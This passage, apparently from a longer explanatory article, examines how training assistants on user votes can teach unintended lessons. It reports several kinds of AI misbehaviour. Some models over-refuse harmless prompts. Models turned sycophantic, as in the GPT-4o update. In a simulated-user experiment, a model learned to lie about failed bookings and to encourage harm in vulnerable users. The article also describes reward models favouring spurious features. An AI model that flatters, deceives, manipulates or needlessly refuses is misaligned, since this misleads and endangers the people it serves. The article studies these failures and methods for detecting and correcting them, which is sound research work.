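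A model that refuses 90% of both risky and harmless prompts is no better at recognising danger than one that refuses nothing. The researchers therefore used Youden's J, which here is essentially the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the risky prompts.

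Nine of 18 leading models often hedged but still helped on the riskiest prompts, which a simple count of refusals would miss. The right number of refusals on those prompts is also debatable, since designing a protein that binds to a toxin could be a step towards an antidote. The researchers also tested a separate set of 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those.

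These results show that over-refusal persists, but they don't connect it to downvotes. Some of it doesn't come from the model. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) carried the same safety-policy code, which the researchers take as a sign of a standard procedure around the model rather than case-by-case reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also distinguishes the model's own refusals from blocks by separate classifiers. Fable and Mythos are one model with two levels of safeguards. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, though it gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The classifiers, which screen what passes between the user and Fable, block some harmless uses because Anthropic wanted a wider margin of safety.

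With the earlier Fable 5, a blocked request could go to a less capable model. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks in one independent set of tests, mostly on science questions. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced changes that cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The changes were meant to help people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means.

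A user who downvotes a blocked request or the weaker model's answer is objecting to the classifier. Training Fable on that vote would not change the classifier, but could teach Fable something irrelevant about biology. The company needs to record which part of the system made the decision before it assigns blame.

Reducing either harmful compliance or unnecessary refusals can increase the other. In tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

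### What a separate safety reward can't settle

The usual way to stop users' votes from eroding proper refusals is to add a second reward for safety, which can outweigh the votes when a request is dangerous. Han and colleagues at Meta did this by training a model to penalise unsafe answers, using expert annotators' comparisons of answers to prompts written with harmful intent.

The assistant still became less safe by their measure. The heart and safety rewards tended to conflict, and safety scores fell by similar amounts whether the heart reward had a low weight or one three times as high. One possible reason is that the safety reward applied only to deliberately adversarial prompts and the heart reward only to prompts from real users. If a real user asked for something dangerous, the heart reward would still have favoured an answer over a refusal, with no safety reward to counteract it.

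Applying both rewards to every prompt would close that gap, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give safety. In the earlier case, where users downvote refusals 10% of the time, suppose the model is 90% sure of its answer. Based on votes alone, answering earns −0.001 and refusing earns −0.10, a difference of 0.099. Suppose also that the safety reward subtracts w whenever an answer helps someone do harm, and that h is the chance of this happening. The model should refuse only if w × h is greater than 0.099.

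| Weight on harm (w) | Chance of harm above which refusing pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 2% |

The model would help almost anyone do almost anything at the lowest weight, and at the highest it would refuse a question that 98 out of 100 people ask for good reasons. No number of votes can show which weight is right, because the people who would be harmed often don't vote. For the same reason, a weight that suits requests for insults would be far too low for requests about pathogens.

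A safety reward that only penalises unsafe answers also gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. It needs examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous, with a penalty for refusing them. Even then, it can be hard to discourage unsafe answers without encouraging needless refusals. In *WildReward*, the corrected labels also made the reward model favour refusing harmless requests.

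The company could ask an LLM judge whether each downvoted refusal was justified. But *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that LLM judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users do, with no such difference for refusals that cite inability. The judge may be right when it disagrees with users, since they have an interest in getting what they asked for, but it may also rate absurd refusals as justified. The company would therefore need to check the judge's ratings for bias too.

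Safety rewards also do little to prevent bluffing. A safety model wouldn't normally penalise an assistant for inventing the author of an obscure poem, and users may prefer an invented name to "I don't know". To keep the assistant willing to admit that it doesn't know, the company has to reward accuracy on questions whose answers it can check.

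## Chat products that trained on user votes, and the drift towards flattery

A model can also avoid downvotes by agreeing with people, even when they are wrong.

### Why agreement wins votes

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers. The numbers below are invented, but three of the downvote rates come from the café example.

| Answer | Number | Downvote rate | Downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and welcome | 600 | 1% | 6 |
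| True but unwelcome | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| False but welcome | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| False and unwelcome | 100 | 30% | 30 |

False answers draw downvotes three times as often as true ones (17.5% compared with 5.8%), so the votes contain some information about accuracy. But unwelcome answers draw them about 15 times as often as welcome ones (23.3% compared with 1.6%). A reward model can often infer from the conversation what the user hoped to hear, but it needs outside information to determine whether the answer is true. Without that information, it will mostly learn to penalise disagreement.

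Better fact-checking would not stop the drift towards flattery. Even if a reward model could identify every false statement, it would correctly predict that users downvote pleasant falsehoods less often than unwelcome truths, so training on its predictions would still favour the falsehoods.

The 5% rate assumes that users notice about one in seven pleasant errors and downvote those 30% of the time. Truthful answers would draw fewer downvotes than pleasant errors only if users noticed about two-thirds of the errors before voting. A café owner who is told that the plan is excellent might not find out otherwise for a year.

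### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users so heavily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other replies were more dangerous. When a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully," according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

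OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals and adjusts the weight of each. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the votes probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

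Giving user votes more weight could make a flattering answer outscore an honest one, even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the honest answer scores one point higher than the flattering one on the primary signal, but two points lower on user votes. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and votes have 10%, the honest answer comes out 0.7 points ahead. If the split changes to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer comes out 0.2 points ahead.

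OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It blamed a combination of changes and did not report a test that isolated the effect of the votes, such as training the same model without them, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the votes. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and decided to trust the users' response. The A/B test was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it relied on thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well on all of them.

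OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

The company then promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and explain even small updates publicly, but it did not promise to stop training on votes.

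### What employees said about the launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had created many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. One member said the team had warned that HH felt off. The model pushed too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released HH anyway because of its results with users.

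OpenAI's teams concluded after the withdrawal that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, according to the same report. This diagnosis is firmer than the one OpenAI published, but the report doesn't describe any experiment that supports it.

The new reward based on user votes may not explain all of the sycophancy, because GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. OpenAI released GG in late March and says it introduced the vote-based reward in the April update. GG presumably became sycophantic without that reward, though its developers may have used other measures of what people like.

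The public reaction also differed from the A/B test. OpenAI's most vocal users complained about HH immediately. They may have had different tastes from the people in the test, or they may have enjoyed the compliments at first and tired of them with repetition, an effect that votes on single answers don't measure.

User complaints and growth targets also added pressure towards flattery. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users called it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

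### Meta's heart reactions

In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions, so the effect of that feedback signal is clearer.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. A ten-point increase in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up votes and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down votes. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but keen users may still be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

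Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the researchers raised the share of hearts in the reward model's million training examples to 10%. All three versions of the assistant started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and each answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
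| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The large percentage increases in hearts amount to few extra hearts. At the higher weight, users gave about 280 more per million answers, on top of roughly 1,000. The 9.7% figure is also imprecise, with a margin of error from below 1% to about 19%. At the same time, the helpfulness score fell by about 5% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

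The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though they didn't get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The model also began signing off with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one example, a user greeted the assistant, which replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, the version with the higher weight repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

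Users often left a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The user's decision to leave probably explained both the goodbye and the heart, but the model learned the spurious lesson that it should say goodbye whether or not the user wanted to leave.

The format of the feedback was probably not the main problem. In a separate test on a public dataset of human preferences, a reward model trained on individually labelled answers was only 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs. But the labels in that test came from people judging how helpful an answer was. The reward model trained on hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers thought it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

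Meta's system did not use downvotes, so it counted silence as negative, whether the answer was bad, good, or a valid refusal. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model is trained to seek approval, but is weaker evidence about a model trained to avoid downvotes. It also did not measure whether the assistant became more likely to agree with users who were wrong, so it is better evidence of a drift towards warmth than towards sycophancy.

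Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then get no reward, even if it attracted many hearts.

### Users who reward manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored how far a model could go if people rewarded harmful answers. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, using KTO and thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users.

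| Situation | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for doing it | To encourage the user |
| A booking fails, which the user can't see | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Advice that led the user to try it and enjoy it | To leave out the risks |
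| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The booking example is closest to the problem of unexplained downvotes. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when they heard about the error, even though the report was accurate and the booking tool was at fault. The fault remained, but the model learned to reduce negative feedback by lying about the booking or raising doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

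The starting model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It appeared even when only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations rewarded it. Those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly.

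Such a small group can matter if the model can recognise its members. Suppose harmful encouragement gains one point with the 2% of users who are vulnerable and loses one point with everyone else. A model that treats all users alike would lose an average of 0.96 points per user by encouraging harm, so training would discourage it. A model that can recognise the vulnerable users could encourage harm only with them, gaining a point each time and losing none, so training would reward it.

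Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Using an LLM judge to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem, so an audit of a reward signal that relies on them could miss it too.

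The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. They also call the scenario unrealistic, since it has users try something harmful and enjoy it. The results are best read as showing that ordinary training on votes can produce a model that finds and exploits users who reward harm, if they exist.

### How people rate flattering advice

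Experiments with real people show a milder version of the same incentive. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in all of the selected posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average.

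The 51% figure may not describe current assistants, because the study's models date from 2025 or earlier. Its 2025 preprint lists GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash among them.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one side or the other.

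Participants rated the supportive replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the supportive AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. But support made people more certain that they were right, by 25% in the live chats, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The experiments with imagined conflicts are the better test of how people treat unwelcome truths, because their critical replies agreed with the community's verdict. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, regardless of what had happened. Some participants may therefore have rated the critical chatbot lower because its criticism was unfair. The experiments show that people prefer support to disapproval, but none included a neutral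 reply, so they don't test the smaller contrast between flattery and balanced advice.

The participants gave ratings on a scale and did not choose whether to vote. In the live chats, the difference in quality was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Even this small difference could affect training, because a method that always selects the higher-scoring answer will favour the supportive one when all else is equal.

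Asking users to explain their votes may not reveal the problem either. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", so someone who upvotes flattery could sincerely say that the answer was balanced.

### When the vote comes before the regret

Votes from a real product show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied "disempowerment" in conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. This means that an assistant leads someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. For example, it might confirm a user's theory that neighbours are spying on them, declare a partner "toxic", or write an emotional message that the user sends unchanged.

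Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in roughly one in 1,300 of about 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. This happened most often through sycophantic validation.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers collected more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model classified each one for signs of moderate or severe risk, and for signs that the harm had happened. The table compares the share of thumbs-up votes in the flagged conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

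| What the assistant distorted | Risk of harm | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Users approved of risky conversations more than other ones. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't simply reflect a tendency to upvote conversations about relationships or health. Approval fell when the conversation showed that someone had acted on the advice or adopted its judgements, often with signs of regret such as "I should have listened to my own intuition."

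People who had come to believe something false kept giving good ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Waiting longer before asking for a vote might therefore help when a user has sent a badly judged message to a former partner, but not when someone still believes a conspiracy theory.

The comparison has weaknesses. The votes come only from people who chose to vote, and the researchers treated each vote as a judgement on the whole conversation. They also couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users who want validation may upvote more often in general.

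Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then selected the answers the reward model scored highest. This selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were. A broader reward can therefore remove most of the preference for disempowering answers found in raw votes, but this one did not favour less disempowering answers. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect.

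Risky conversations became more common in the voting data over the year. Anthropic could not say why, but one possibility is that better models get fewer votes about basic failures, so votes about other matters make up a larger share. The same would apply to downvotes. In the original café calculation, unwelcome truths caused 45% of the downvotes. If factual errors fell from 10% of answers to 2% and the other problems stayed as common, that share would rise to 61%. A developer who assumes that downvotes mean errors will therefore be wrong more often as the model becomes more accurate.

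### How sycophantic are assistants now?

Anthropic wrote in its 2026 summary of the disempowerment study that sycophancy had declined from one generation of models to the next but had not disappeared. The current level is hard to express as a single number because researchers measure several behaviours.

Some tests challenge a model's answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that when Laban and colleagues asked ten models "are you sure?", the models changed 46% of their answers on average across seven classification tasks. Changing an answer isn't always sycophantic, since the first one may have been wrong. SycEval, which uses four increasingly forceful objections, therefore counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. SYCON Bench continues the argument over several messages and records how soon and how often the model changes its position, according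 to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

Small choices in these tests can change the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that models appear more or less sycophantic depending on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion. It also relays a concern that researchers typically score sycophancy with automated judges whose scores nobody has compared with human perceptions. A drop in the score between models is therefore more informative when both were tested with the same wording and judge.

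Researchers also disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it at different stages of training. It uses SycEval, a test of whether models repeat users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology, and ELEPHANT, which measures how far models protect a user's self-image. Measuring each stage is useful because if a model already agrees too readily before it learns from any ratings, removing votes from later training would not be enough to stop it.

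A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you." A test that counts agreement with users' claims would not mark this reply as sycophantic, because it contradicts the user, even though it may be what the user hoped to hear.

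## Checking which lesson a model has learned

A sycophancy test can show that a model flatters people, but not whether it learned to do so from votes. To find out, developers can take two answers to the same prompt that differ in one property and compare their reward scores.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an inquiry. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

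The habit grew with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI checked which responses mentioned goblins. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

The instructions explained part of this. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared answers written during training for the same task, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". This reward came from personality training, not user votes, but a company could audit a reward based on votes the same way.

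An answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself mattered.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without it. OpenAI also found many mentions of both in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. An audit therefore has to include conversations where the reward never applied.

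OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the same habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against it in Codex, its coding agent.

### Finding properties nobody thought to check

OpenAI checked for goblins because one researcher had noticed them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find such properties without naming them in advance, and applies it to seven datasets in which people had chosen between two answers.

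The method turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about four features from a list of 32. A language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, allowing for length.

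| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| HH-RLHF, on helpfulness and harmlessness | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Community Alignment, on differing values | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

These few features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some annotators had written their reasons, and 60.4% of those reasons matched one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

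The sustainability result shows how easily a feature can be misread. Most of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so they probably weren't hostile to environmentalism. The researchers read the examples and found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. A reward model trained on the annotators' choices might penalise the subject even when a user asks about it.

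*UNMASK* (2026) describes another automated search, which found that length, formatting and refusal phrases predicted preferences in a public benchmark. On maths questions, a didactic opening was rewarded more than correctness.

Both methods need pairs of answers, so a company with only a downvoted answer would have to generate another for comparison. They also can't detect a preference about something that never differs between the two answers in a pair. And as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, a feature that predicts people's choices may not have caused them.

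One remedy is to show people the inference and let them correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student cares about small classes, but a standard preference model could equally attribute the choice to Brown coming first alphabetically. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the researchers described the model's inferences in plain words, and participants' corrections helped it predict their other choices. This may be harder for chat answers, because the named properties covered about 6% of the variation between them, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

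### Editing answers to find the cause

Developers can test a suspected cause more directly by editing it into or out of an answer. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain why this is better than comparing the average scores of answers with and without it. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, a reward model that penalizes only typos will seem to penalize negativity.

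Edits have a similar problem, because a language model told to change one thing often changes others. The researchers demonstrated this with a property that shouldn't matter, whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them. One review received the following scores.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
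|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten to start with a consonant | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again to start with a vowel | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the first two versions suggests that the vowel costs two points. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. Comparing the second and third versions gives the right answer, zero, because both have been through the rewriter. The method therefore estimates a property's effect as the average of

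R(version with the property) − R(version without it),

where R is the reward model's score and both versions are rewrites. It works if the rewriter makes similar side changes in both directions and those changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the property is present.

Reber and colleagues estimated that length had a much smaller effect on real reward models than a simple comparison implied, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of how people measure it. A developer who shortened every answer in response could be fixing the wrong thing. The test is cheap, at roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice. To test for flattery, a company could rewrite its discouraging café answers to be encouraging, rewrite them back, and compare the predicted downvote rates.

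Editing answers can also check a language model's guess about why one answer scored higher than another. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put each guess through two tests. Adding the supposed reason to the lower-scoring answer had to raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer had to lower its score. GPT-4o's guesses passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. The researchers then trained small models to prefer guesses that had passed, and the best of these models passed both tests 41% to 48% of the time.

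GPT-4o is an old model, and some correct guesses may have failed because the answers were edited badly. Even so, the result is a warning for any company that asks a language model to explain downvotes and then trains on the explanations. Researchers can test a guess about a reward model by having it score as many edited answers as they like, but a company usually can't go back to the user who left a downvote.

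He and colleagues used their method to find six suspicious habits that one reward model favoured, including padding, formal wording and repeating the user's details. They added such habits to answers people had rejected, without improving the content, and retrained three reward models to keep ranking those answers lower. One model's score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from more data.

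### Reward models that ignore accompanying features

Developers can try to build a reward model that resists biases in general, instead of looking for them one by one. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides these efforts into methods that weaken the influence of irrelevant features and methods that strengthen that of relevant ones.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. It splits the reward model's representation of an answer into two parts and lets only one of them affect the score. Training limits how much information the part that affects the score can carry, and removes from the other part anything useful for predicting preferences.

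To test this, they planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, it was equally common in both. A standard reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while theirs lost 1.7 points. An earlier method that also limits information but doesn't split the representation lost 4.0 points, so the limit probably provides much of the protection.

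Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, take the second approach. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also sees pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question, which it learns to score equally because neither answer is any use. For these pairs, training minimises

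−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores and σ is the same S-shaped function as in KTO. The expression is smallest when d is zero.

With one base model, the new reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark was 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for an earlier method of removing biases. Its accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions was 87.1%, up from 74.7%. It also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change that leave an answer's meaning intact, such as paraphrasing. When Srivastava and colleagues used it to choose among a model's answers, fewer of the chosen answers were harmful, and harmless prompts were refused at a similar rate. With some base models, the new reward model did slightly worse than the earlier method on difficult chat questions.

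The second approach could do more about sycophancy than the first. The planted phrase was a spurious feature because it had nothing to do with why people preferred an answer, but flattery is often part of the reason. Even if the first approach perfectly identified the causes of users' votes, its reward model would still reward flattery. The second approach can exclude flattery because someone decides beforehand which qualities should count. If a language model makes that decision, though, the reward model may inherit LLM judges' tendency to miss errors they can't correct themselves.

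### Measuring what votes miss

Developers also need to test the trained assistant on things they care about and users may not notice. Take the earlier example of 1,000 answers, of which 800 were true and 81 drew downvotes. Suppose one new version corrects the 100 false and unwelcome answers, making them true and welcome. Another leaves those alone and replaces the 200 unwelcome truths with pleasant falsehoods. If the downvote rates for each kind of answer stay the same, the results are:

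| Version | Downvotes | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 800 |
| Errors corrected | 52 | 900 |
| Unwelcome truths replaced | 51 | 600 |

An A/B test that counted downvotes would slightly favour the last version. A test on questions with known answers would reject it immediately.

Accuracy tests won't detect every spurious lesson. An assistant can avoid errors by refusing to answer, so the developer also has to test for over-refusal. To test for sycophancy, the developer could ask about the same café plan twice, once as its owner and once as a rival, and see whether the assistant's assessment changes. The developer should keep these tests out of training, since a model can learn to pass them without losing the habit.

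Regret takes longer to measure. A company could ask a random sample of users, some weeks after they received an answer, whether they had acted on it and how it turned out. Using these outcomes as a reward would be harder. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to predict from individual answers than hearts are.

### Should votes be a reward or an alarm?

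After OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" because we don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, another critic, argued that the source of a reward determines how much harm a shortcut can do. A model that finds a shortcut to users' approval manipulates people, which does more harm than getting some maths answers right for bad reasons.

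On this view, votes should only be used to alert staff to problems, never for training. If downvotes on medical answers double in a week, staff read a sample, find the fault and fix it. Because staff look for the cause themselves, the ambiguity of an unexplained downvote matters much less.

Han and colleagues argue for using votes as a reward. Companies usually rely instead on paid annotators who follow company guidelines, and whose judgments may not reflect what ordinary users want. Han and colleagues argue that a company can limit the damage from using votes by weighing them against other rewards, and they considered their lower weight on hearts a healthy balance.

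That balance depends on the company measuring whatever the votes might damage. Meta detected the loss of helpfulness because it scored helpfulness, and it noticed the needless goodbyes by reading answers. The researchers admit that reading answers doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes, and that they can't fully know what this reward contains because users define it. These limits support Lowe's warning more than they support the researchers' own method.

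They also propose a use for their heart predictor between reward and alarm, which is to block the release of any model it predicts users will like less. They would combine this with checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety, because the predictor mainly captures positive tone. This rule still puts some pressure on the model, because a company that builds many versions and keeps releasing the ones users like best is selecting for flattery, even if no votes are used in training. The rule would also block a version that became less popular because it was more honest.

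Downvotes rise when an assistant becomes annoying, but they fall when it starts telling people what they want to hear, so an alarm based on downvotes would not go off as sycophancy spread. A company that uses votes only as an alarm therefore needs the same independent tests as one that trains on them.

Investigation is also slow. If an assistant receives 100,000 downvotes a week and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, reading them all would take more than 400 full-time staff. Two people could read a random sample of 400, which is enough to estimate the common causes. But if one downvote in 1,000 came from a dangerous error, training would use all 100 examples, while the reviewers would have only a 33% chance of seeing even one.

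It would also use the other 99,900 without anyone checking what they meant. If a reviewer draws a wrong conclusion, it is at least written down, and a colleague can test it before anyone changes the model. Training leaves no such record of a wrong lesson, which can spread to other settings and into the next model before anyone finds the source, as happened with the goblins.

One confirmed cause can apply to thousands of votes, so an investigation can cover more cases than people read. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users were voting against proper refusals, then reversed the preferences in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data answered 46.2% of a benchmark's safety questions correctly, up from 8.9%. Guessing would get 25%. The model's performance on the other subjects didn't measurably fall.
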